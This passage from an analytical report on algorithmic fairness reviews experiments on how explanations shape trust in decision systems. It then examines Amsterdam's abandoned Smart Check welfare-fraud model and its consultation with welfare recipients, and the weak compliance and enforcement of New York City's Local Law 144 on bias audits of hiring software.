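When learners had little information, the disappointed ones trusted the system about one standard deviation less than the others did. This difference disappeared when learners received the short account, but returned when they were shown the individual grades. Kizilcec concludes that designers should aim for "not too little and not too much" transparency.

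That advice may help raise trust, but the experiment cannot show whether the trust was deserved, because everyone's grade came from the same algorithm. A learner with an unfairly low grade and one who had overrated a poor essay would both count as disappointed, and the same paragraph might reassure them both. The individual grades were the only information that would have let a learner check the adjustment. They may have revealed real unfairness or just confused people, since the high group reported understanding the process less well than the medium group. The experiment was also small, with an average of 17 learners behind each figure in the table.

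Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, compared explanations with other safeguards. Their 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional applicant whose request for a loan a bank had rejected with the help of an algorithm. The researchers randomly varied four features of the story:

- Explanation: some participants saw how much each factor had counted and what would have got the loan approved.
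- Human oversight: in some versions, a bank employee reviewed cases in which the algorithm had low confidence.
- Contestability: Kim could not contest the decision, could object and send new information, or could ask a different person to decide again.
- Stakes: Kim wanted the loan either to buy a house or to go on holiday.

Explanations improved participants' ratings of the information Kim received and accounted for 22% of the variation in those ratings, excluding variation due to the other features. The right to contest improved ratings of the procedure and accounted for 14%. Neither human oversight nor the stakes had a detectable effect on these ratings. Participants' overall sense of fairness depended much more on the procedure than on the information.

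Even so, participants did not think the right to contest gave Kim much say. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's chance to express a view at −1.84 without that right, −0.81 when Kim could object, and −0.65 when Kim could ask for a new decision-maker. They rated Kim's influence over the outcome below −1 in all three versions.

Yurrita and colleagues did not vary the quality of the decision either. Kim always submitted the same kinds of information and was always rejected, and participants had no way to know whether the bank was right. They were also imagining someone else's rejection. Their opinions of human oversight are a poor substitute for evidence about it, because an employee who reviews uncertain cases might catch most of the bank's mistakes or none, and participants did not know which.

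### People who win think the process fairer

Yurrita and colleagues had good reason to give everyone the same rejection, because people's opinion of a process depends on what they get from it. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) told participants that an algorithm had passed or failed them. Those who failed rated the process about one point less fair on a seven-point scale. The researchers had assigned the results at random, so failing was no evidence that the process was bad.

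Wang and colleagues also varied whether the algorithm was biased between groups. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Fairness Perceptions and Retention in Repeated Interactions* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2022) reports that participants rated the unbiased version as fairer, but that their own outcomes affected their ratings more. This is some evidence that people's fairness judgments are calibrated to actual bias, though the researchers gave participants information about bias that few real applicants have.

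Gemalmaz and Yin gave people repeated experience of a system. Participants played small business owners, in a red group or a blue group, who could apply to a bank for a loan in up to ten rounds. Each application cost 50 coins and an approval earned 100. Players faced either a fair AI system or one that favoured the red group, with these chances of approval:

| | High credit score | Low credit score |
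|---|---|---|
| Fair system, either group | 70% | 30% |
| Biased system, red group | 90% | 40% |
| Biased system, blue group | 50% | 20% |

Under the biased system, a blue player with a high score would only break even on average, while a red player with the same score would gain 40 coins a round. After each application, players also saw how many simulated applicants the bank had approved in each group, out of at least 1,000 in total. About half of these applicants had high scores, so the biased system would approve roughly 65% of the red group and 35% of the blue. Real applicants are unlikely to get such clear evidence of bias after every decision.

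Players' fairness ratings depended on whether the system favoured their own group, not on whether it treated the groups equally. In a second experiment, players did pay attention to how the bank treated others. Their willingness to keep applying depended mainly on their own chances, but their fairness ratings also reflected whether they were ahead of the other group and how generous the bank seemed overall. Some red players may have noticed the bias and not minded it. The groups were only colours in a game, so people who have experienced discrimination might react differently.

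This is a problem for operators that survey applicants about whether a system is fair, because a biased system could get a higher average rating than a fair one if most applicants belong to the favoured group.

### Can explanations help people tell the difference?

Schoeffer and Kuehl (2021) argue in *Appropriate Fairness Perceptions?* that an explanation works only if it raises perceived fairness for fair systems but not for unfair ones. They designed an experiment to test this with two loan systems, one that approves men and women at equal rates and one that decides mostly by gender. Each participant would see rejections by one of the systems, with one of four kinds of explanation or none.

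The most important result would be the difference between the ratings of the two systems. Suppose that people who see no explanation rate both systems 4 out of 7. An explanation helps them judge if it raises the fair system's rating to 5 and lowers the unfair one's to 3, whereas if it raises both to 5, people are happier but no better at telling the systems apart. Schoeffer and Kuehl published the design as work in progress, without results. They knew of only one earlier experiment, by Dodge and colleagues in 2019, that had randomly varied the fairness of a system based on real data.

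Other research shows that people do respond when an explanation reveals unfairness. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a literature review, describes an experiment in which explanations lowered perceived fairness when they helped people see that a distribution was uneven, and raised it when they helped people see that it was equal. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants judged hiring decisions that came with an openly discriminatory explanation, an explanation based on the applicant's experience, or no explanation. They rated the decisions with the discriminatory explanation as much less fair, and the differences between the three versions accounted for 33% of the variation in ratings.

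Outside the laboratory, however, the operator usually writes the explanation. *Blaming Humans and Machines* points out that admitting to hiring by gender is illegal in the United States and many other places, so a real employer would not give the discriminatory explanation. An employer who discriminates would be more likely to cite the applicant's lack of experience, as a fair employer might. An explanation that both would give is not an informative assurance, even if the applicant finds it satisfying.

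*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments in which the style of explanation affected people's sense of justice mainly when they saw several styles. A rejected applicant normally sees only one, so she has nothing to compare it with.

Even people who can see a disparity may disagree about whether it is unfair. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people about a hospital's system for detecting cancer. They recruited participants partly through a university's computing department and data science groups. In one question, a model trained only on patients of Race A was 88% accurate, and one trained only on patients of Race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated three possible final systems: one with 88% accuracy for both races, one with 83% for both, and one with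 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B.

When participants had no information about such a gap, or when the separate models were equally accurate, they preferred equal accuracy. When they saw a gap, they tended to think the system that preserved it was fairer. This is surprising because, in the example above, that system is worse for Race B than the 88% system and no better for Race A. Participants may have suspected that equal accuracy was artificial. They accepted a gap less readily if they blamed it on biased or unbalanced data than if they thought one group's cancers were harder to detect.

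Tong and colleagues varied the systems, but their experiment can't measure calibration because it has no agreed answer about which system is fair. Schoeffer and Kuehl planned to address this by checking that participants accepted the standard of fairness that the unfair system violated. The findings also suggest that an operator could easily make a disparity look acceptable by attributing it to a natural difference between groups, even without investigating the cause.

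### Accurate information about a racist model

An explanation can mislead people without containing anything false. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted every Black man would fail the American bar exam and everyone else would pass. They showed 83 people eight of its predictions and asked whether each candidate would pass.

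One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and basic facts such as the university where computer scientists had developed the model. Another group also saw statistics on its accuracy. The last group saw everything, including charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All of this information was true, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender. The model was less accurate (93.7%) than predicting a pass for everyone (94.8%), but its accuracy could sound impressive without that comparison. The profiles of similar candidates showed their actual exam results but not what the model would have predicted for them.

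People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other groups. Their average trust score was 25.3, against 16.8 in the group with the least information. The extra information also raised ratings of racial fairness, but had no significant effect on ratings of gender bias, overall bias or ethics. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out exactly how the model made its predictions.

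Correll and colleagues used the same unfair model throughout, so they could not compare trust in it with trust in a fair one. Their experiment is still evidence of miscalibrated trust, because trust rose in a model that deserved none. The participants were observers, and a Black man whom the model had failed might have looked harder for a reason, but he would have seen only his own result, while the participants saw eight.

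Information about the bias itself seems to work better. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), people without expertise decided whether to grant parole, with and without advice from an AI system. In one condition they also saw a chart of the system's overall bias, and the paper reports that such explanations made decisions fairer. The experiment did not compare fair systems with unfair ones, and its participants made the decisions instead of being affected by them. A prisoner might benefit if a parole board saw the chart, even if he never saw it.

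### The value of being heard

One could object that explanations need not make people better judges of software, since people may reasonably want reasons and a hearing even without that benefit. Kizilcec cites the theory of procedural justice, which holds that people can accept a bad outcome if they consider the process fair. In the loan experiment, 47 of the 267 participants said that applicants should be able to discuss a decision with a person, and some of them hoped that the person would show compassion. Applicants may value the respect an official shows by listening to them, whatever the official decides.

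That is a real benefit, but a hearing is worth much less if it cannot change anything, as when the officials Arnstein described in Providence and New Haven listened to residents. The low ratings for Kim's influence suggest that people can see this, at least when they are not disappointed themselves.

A more demanding aim is to help people challenge mistakes. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as providing information that a decision subject can use to demand that a decision be revoked. That information need not be an explanation. If a bank tells an applicant that its model was very uncertain about her, she can argue for a review even if she doesn't know how the model works, though she may need help making the argument. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues,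 2025), decision subjects asked for help understanding decisions, support in contesting them, and clarity about who was responsible.

Researchers could count who appeals to test whether an explanation helps people recognize wrong decisions. Suppose a city's software wrongly rejects 100 people and rightly rejects 900. If nobody can tell which group they are in and 15% of each group appeal, the city receives 150 appeals, 15 from people it wrongly rejected. If a better explanation leads 60% of the wrongly rejected to appeal, but only 10% of the others, the city still receives 150 appeals, but 60 are from people it wrongly rejected. Reviewers can then correct four times as many mistakes for the same work.

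A letter that merely reassured everyone might cut appeals to 5% in both groups. The city would receive only 50 appeals and might get better ratings for fairness, but reviewers would never see 95 of its 100 mistakes.

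## Amsterdam's welfare fraud algorithm and the council that opposed it

The Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years, after using an algorithm to create risk profiles. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, an algorithm for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, and it later asked people on welfare what they thought of the plan. They were judging a real system, whereas participants in the fairness experiments mostly judged invented ones. They advised the city to stop, but it went ahead with a pilot on real applications before abandoning the system in November 2023.

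### How Smart Check worked

The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. An Amsterdam caseworker reads every welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and visit her home unannounced. She may wait longer for her money while they investigate. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

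The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's screening, send fewer people to investigators and find real problems in a larger share of the cases it sent. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Welfare recipients must repay any money they were not entitled to. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the city aimed to prevent such debts, not to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

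Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model whose predictions people can trace back to specific characteristics. It used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and sent anyone with a risk score above 0.56 for investigation. The final version did not use gender, nationality or age. The designers also tried to avoid characteristics that can reveal an applicant's likely ethnicity, such as postcodes.

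The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, so if officials had been harsher on one group, it could learn to be harsher on that group too. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that more than half of these past cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

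### The advice to stop

In the autumn of 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives that advised the city on work and welfare. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the staff explained the model's purpose, data and variables, an analysis of its bias, and how it would change officials' work. They then took questions. Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, says the Council distrusted the system from the start. The Council still distrusted it after two more meetings.

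In March 2022 the Council formally advised the city to stop. The model used year of birth at the time, and the Council argued that treating age as a risk factor for fraud was discriminatory. It also thought processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Its broadest objection was that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

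The city removed age and other variables that might lead to discrimination, and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. But it continued the project, and the Council withdrew. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the Council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion in that group", though he joined the team only after the Council had left.

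The Council had reason to object that the software was disproportionate. Out of 1,000 applicants, about 30 would be committing fraud, so the software would score 970 honest people to help find them. The city replied in *Researchworthiness*, the public entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, that a more accurate model would make investigations more proportionate because fewer people would go through one unnecessarily. At a rate of 7%, caseworkers would flag about 70 of the 1,000, and more than 35 of those would have done nothing wrong. A good model could spare some of them. The Council's concern was how many people the software would score, while the city focused on how many officials would investigate. Both positions are reasonable, but the city's argument works only if the model is better than a caseworker, which nobody had shown by March 2022.

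### Bias tests and reweighting

Two months after the Council's advice, the city ran its first realistic test of the model, using applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30% more often than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one.

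Whether this counts as bias depends on the definition of fairness. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The second row suggests bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the third suggests bias against Dutch ones, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose the measure in the second row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

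The city then reweighted the training data. Cases of non-Western applicants whose applications had problems counted for less, and cases of those who had done nothing wrong counted for more. For Western applicants, the city did the reverse. When it tested the retrained model, the gap between the two groups on its chosen measure had almost disappeared.

However, closing one gap can widen another. The first model correctly flagged about 21% of Dutch applicants and 35% of non-Dutch ones. Suppose those figures stay the same and the model now wrongly flags 15% of each group. Then 15 of every 36 flagged Dutch applicants (42%) would be wrongly flagged, compared with 15 of every 50 flagged non-Dutch applicants (30%). The gap in the third row would grow from 6 percentage points to 12. Lighthouse Reports found that this gap did grow substantially, and that the reweighted model also became less fair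 to parents.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the model. Outsiders had no way to know whether these reviewers would have rejected a worse model, so they couldn't tell how much the approvals meant. The officer worked for the city, and Deloitte had a €35,000 contract with it.

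### The pilot

Between April and August 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time investigators acted on its flags. The bias returned, but against different groups:

| Who did the screening | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Little difference | Men |
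| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. The journalists found that it also wrongly flagged parents more often than other people, a difference the city had not checked for. De Koning's team wanted about another year to improve it. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the project, and the elected city council agreed in April 2024.

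### Why the two accounts of the pilot differ

The city says on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, that the number of false positives fell, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists concluded that the model sent more people to investigators, was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to send, and was biased.

Part of the disagreement must come from the lack of a proper comparison between the model and caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. But according to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there were no caseworker results from the same months to compare it with. The register entry describes officials checking applications after the model had labelled them. These checks can catch a wrong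 flag, but they don't show whom a caseworker would have flagged without the model. Anyone comparing the two had to use figures from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

The two sides may also have counted different things. Suppose caseworkers flagged 100 people, 55 of them wrongly, and the model flagged 150, 80 of them wrongly. The share of wrong flags would fall from 55% to 53%, but 25 more people would face a needless investigation. One of the city's goals for the pilot was to reduce the proportion of false positives. Its claim that the number fell is harder to explain, because the number must have risen if the model flagged more people and was right about as often as before. Perhaps the city counted false positives only after an official had removed some of the flags. The city published no figures with this claim, so the journalists' version, which comes with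 data and code, is better supported.

The accounts of bias may describe the same result. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. That is a gap of about 22%, but an unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 15% of the time. The city could fairly call such a result inconclusive. If the model had wrongly flagged three times as many people of each sex, the same percentage gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. De Koning complained that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate, and a pilot of this size was never likely to prove that it did not.

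Problem cases were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. Lighthouse Reports suspects that this made the threshold of 0.56 too low, so the model flagged too many applicants. The city could have raised the threshold, but that might not have corrected the reversal of the bias, which is harder to explain.

### Did the consultation work?

The city presents Smart Check as a success for participation, and the Council deserves much of the credit. It warned of discrimination before the city had tested the model on recent applications. Before the pilot, the developers removed variables that the Council had pointed out as potentially discriminatory, which is more than the speakers at Chhabra are known to have achieved. The politicians who ended the project shared the Council's concerns.

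It is much less clear that the Council helped to end the project. Groot Wassink explained that he would have found it hard to defend an algorithm with "enormous bias", and other parties would rightly have criticised him. The team had known since the first tests that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias. After the benefits scandal, the city might have set that condition without advice from welfare recipients. If the pilot had found no bias, the Council's objections about personal data and democratic control would have been just as strong, but the city would probably have continued.

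The best argument that the consultation was tokenistic is that the people affected could change the system but not refuse it. They also had no contract like the one at Stillwater that they could enforce. On Arnstein's ladder this is placation, the highest of the tokenistic rungs. Nor did the Council choose the subject of the consultation. Van der Vliet and other advocates thought the city should worry more about the rising cost of living, the paperwork that welfare recipients face and officials' distrust of them. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied.

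Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They argue that in urban planning, formal consultation often legitimises an unjust plan, and workshops become a performance if experts ignore what people tell them. They distinguish three kinds of participation: work, in which people supply data or labour, often without knowing it; short-term consultation; and "participation as justice", a lasting partnership. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) likens these to Arnstein's ladder and describes partners in the third kind as helping to decide whether a model should be built at all. In Amsterdam, the people in the 3,400 old investigations had supplied the training data and the Council was consulted about how to build the model, but no welfare recipient had a vote on whether to build it.

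The city has since used the Council's involvement to promote its approach. openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* praises the Council's "valuable input" on Smart Check without mentioning that the Council had advised the city to stop, though the city's longer account of the case does mention it. The guidelines also sensibly advise organisers to be clear from the start about what they will do with people's input. If staff had told the Council at the first meeting that it could change the variables but not end the project, its members could have decided whether taking part was worth their time.

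But the city gave the journalists its code almost as soon as they asked, which a cynical operator would not have done, even though Lighthouse Reports was about to publish a critical investigation of a similar system in Rotterdam. There is also a reasonable case against giving the Participation Council a veto. Fifteen unelected people would have been deciding for about 35,000 welfare recipients, and a better model might have spared some of those recipients an investigation. The elected city council has a stronger claim to decide, but it learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, one of its members, felt that it was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. The city could have put the Participation Council's advice to the elected council in 2022 and let it decide before the pilot.

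### Going back to caseworkers

Ending the pilot restored a process that the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, calls the decision "a bit like no decision" for this reason. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

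Van der Vliet replies that the Council had always said the old process discriminated too. Replacing it with a model whose errors fell on the same groups would not have helped. By the journalists' figures, going back to caseworkers also reduced the number of needless investigations, because the model flagged more people without being right noticeably more often.

Withdrawing an algorithm can carry risks of its own, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. Critics of an algorithm should therefore compare it with the process that would replace it, and a city can help by measuring its caseworkers' errors first, as Amsterdam did.

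### The public register

The Netherlands already has a public register of government algorithms, much like the one the fracking laws suggested for AI. Its entry for Smart Check explains the model's purpose, its data sources and the role of human staff. The entry also claims that the model treats groups more equally than the old process did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and assesses applications better than a member of staff does.

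The city submitted the entry in spring 2023, when its tests supported those claims. The entry was last changed in September 2025, two years after the pilot ended, and still includes the claims. It marks the system as out of use but omits the pilot's results and the Participation Council's advice. Someone who relied on the entry would think the city had retired a fair and effective model.

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, found similar weaknesses in the register of a Dutch municipality that they do not name. They studied its entry for Avola, a tool that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and advises caseworkers. Eight people took part: four municipal staff, two from the office of the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between residents and the city, and two from civil society organisations.

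The entry stated that the municipality had assessed Avola's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but not what the assessments had found. The researchers obtained the fundamental rights assessment. In answer to a question about how it measured errors, the municipality had written that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. De Troya and colleagues found no evidence of rights violations, but they warn that merely announcing an assessment may give the public a "false sense of security". An operator can announce an assessment regardless of its findings, even if the operator never counted the errors.

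The study was small and included no welfare applicants. Its participants were the kind of people most likely to use a register, but even they were left with more questions than answers. De Troya and colleagues recommend designing registers with ombudsmen, journalists and campaigners in mind, who are better able to use technical information on an applicant's behalf. Most residents likewise learned about the toxics inventory through newspapers and campaign groups. Registers may also improve an organisation's own conduct. De Troya and colleagues cite research by Nieuwenhuizen that found a "disciplinary effect", in which having to fill in an entry makes officials list their algorithms and think about the risks.

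### The five questions

The city gave the Participation Council detailed assurances, but most welfare recipients would have had to look for them in the register. In October 2023 the city's auditors recommended telling people personally when an algorithm uses their data. The city's executive accepted this in a letter, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), and promised to work out how to do it for existing algorithms by the end of 2024. This suggests that applicants were not routinely notified this way during the pilot.

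The timing was good in that the Council gave its advice more than a year before the pilot. But it had to judge the model before a test revealed its heavy bias, and the Council had already withdrawn when the results arrived.

Smart Check was much easier to examine than most government software. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote their own tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back totals for each group. The journalists had to trust the city to report the results honestly, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the arrangement was the first of its kind, as far as the newsroom knows. The findings came out in June 2025, too late for anyone in the pilot to use them.

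The Council influenced which variables the model used, but not whether the city tried it on real applicants. The Council had been discontinued by 2024, so it could not advise on any successor to Smart Check.

Ending the project protected future applicants but gave no remedy to people the model had already wrongly flagged for investigation. An appeal is of little use to someone who received her benefit only after officials had gone through her bank statements.

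## New York City's notices to job applicants screened by software

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to tell job applicants when software will screen them, and to publish a yearly check of that software for bias. It was the first government to require such checks of commercial software. A few months later, researchers looked at 391 employers and found notices at 13. They could not tell how many of the other 378 were breaking the law.

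### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) covers software that scores, classifies or makes recommendations about job applicants or employees seeking promotion. An employer can screen people with this software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the software, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess.

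The law covers a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this phrase narrowly, to mean that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. For example, the law applies if an employer deciding whom to interview gives a software score 40% of the weight, and a recruiter's opinion and a written test 30% each. It does not apply if the score and the recruiter's opinion count for 35% each, although the software may keep out nearly the same people.

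According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide to the law, employers can post the notice in the careers section of their website without naming any job. Ten business days later, they can use the tool for any job, including those they have not yet advertised. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process if one is available, but employers do not have to offer one.

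### What an impact ratio tells an applicant

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The main result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for a job, and the tool passes 60 of the women and 90 of the men. The selection rates are 30% and 45%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.45, or 0.67. US regulators' rule of thumb is that a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, may indicate discrimination. The tool would have had to pass 72 women to reach a ratio of 0.8.

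A woman who reads this figure learns that women passed the screening two-thirds as often as men, but not whether the rejected women were as well qualified as the men who passed, or whether a human recruiter would have rejected even more of them. The required audit does not cover age or disability. A high ratio also does not mean that a tool is good at choosing employees. A lottery would have a ratio close to 1, and so might the German video-interview system that responded to bookcases in the background, if men and women were equally likely to have one behind them.

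If a tool gives scores without selecting anyone, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 510 of the men and 490 of the women score above the median. The women's share divided by the men's is 0.96. But if the employer interviews only the 100 people with the highest scores, and 80 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

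Employers that use the same tool can also share an audit, as long as each contributes its own data. If one employer's results favour men and another's favour women to the same degree, the combined ratio could be 1.

Local Law 144 does not require an employer to act on a bad audit result. In a sample audit that DCWP made up to illustrate its rule, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33 for "culture fit". An employer could publish such a figure and keep using the tool without violating this law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. By contrast, since January 2026 Illinois has required employers to tell employees about AI used in employment decisions and has made it a civil rights violation to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

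### Looking for the notices

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports the results. The researchers chose mostly employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on the job sites LinkedIn and Indeed.

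| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notices that employers sent by email.

Students often gave up without finding anything, after clicking through an average of 17 pages for a notice and 19 for an audit. Some employers put the documents in the website footer, and others put them in a list of frequently asked questions or among privacy policies and diversity reports. Only 31% of the documents that students saved as possible audits were audits, though the researchers had told them to save anything that looked plausible. In some of the supposed notices, the company said that it did not use such tools. One employer published an audit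 but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not apply to its software.

An applicant who spent half an hour on this for each of 50 jobs would need 25 hours. None of the audits explained the figures well enough to help her decide whether to apply. They did not even have to mention that a lower ratio means a larger disparity. Only three notices described the data the tool used.

### Null compliance

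The researchers could not say that the other employers had broken the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use a covered tool, might not have heard of the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have decided to hide an audit it had done. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that posts nothing is breaking the law. It arises because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and the answer depends on how much weight they give the software, which outsiders cannot see. Two companies can use the same tool, and an applicant may be entitled to an audit at only one of them. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

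An applicant who finds no posted audit learns little about whether an employer uses a covered tool. For a rough calculation, suppose that 600 out of 1,000 employers use one and 48 of those 600 post an audit, so that the share of all employers posting one is close to the 5% that the students found. Of the 952 employers that post nothing, 552 use a covered tool. The probability that a given employer uses one therefore falls only from 60% before she searches to 58% after she finds no audit.

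The researchers recommend that such laws cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. They also recommend requiring employers to send their audits to a common repository. The city could go further and require every employer to declare whether it uses screening software. An employer that declared nothing would then be breaking the law, and one that wanted to hide its software would have to lie, which the city could punish.

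### Why the published ratios look so good

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. The tools may treat most groups similarly, or employers may be withholding poor results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market produce ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Auditors have a commercial interest in saying that tools need auditing, but their account fits one documented case, in which an employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. That employer may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

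Employers have a reason to hide bad audit results, because a rejected applicant or a federal regulator could use them in court. The fine for each violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year. The researchers argue that a discrimination case could cost much more, but the only settlement they mention over biased hiring software was for $365,000. That is less than the maximum fine for a year, so hiding an audit is safe only if the city is unlikely to notice.

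If employers publish mainly good results, a good ratio is weak evidence that a tool is fair. The audits also omitted about 20% of the ratios, as the rules allow when a group makes up less than 2% of the data. Most of the missing figures were for indigenous groups. The exception has a statistical reason, since a ratio based on three or four people means very little, but it leaves the smallest groups with no assurance.

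### The Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

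The gap suggests that DCWP's review was not very thorough, but the choice of companies matters more. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP took the 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published audits. Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled the lists. Even a perfect review could not have caught an employer that published nothing.

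DCWP relied on complaints to find the rest. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of those calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Under DCWP's guide, a complaint should include the tool's name and type, but an applicant who received no notice is unlikely to know them. From October 2027, Connecticut will require the notice to include the tool's trade name.

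In June 2025, Commissioner Mayuga told the city council that DCWP had received few complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She also said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed. DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. This is unsurprising, because three in four complaints might never have reached the department, and it had checked only employers that came forward.

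DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to fix the handling of complaints and to consult the city's technology office about bias audits. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up ways of finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller found.

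### Enforcement in 2026

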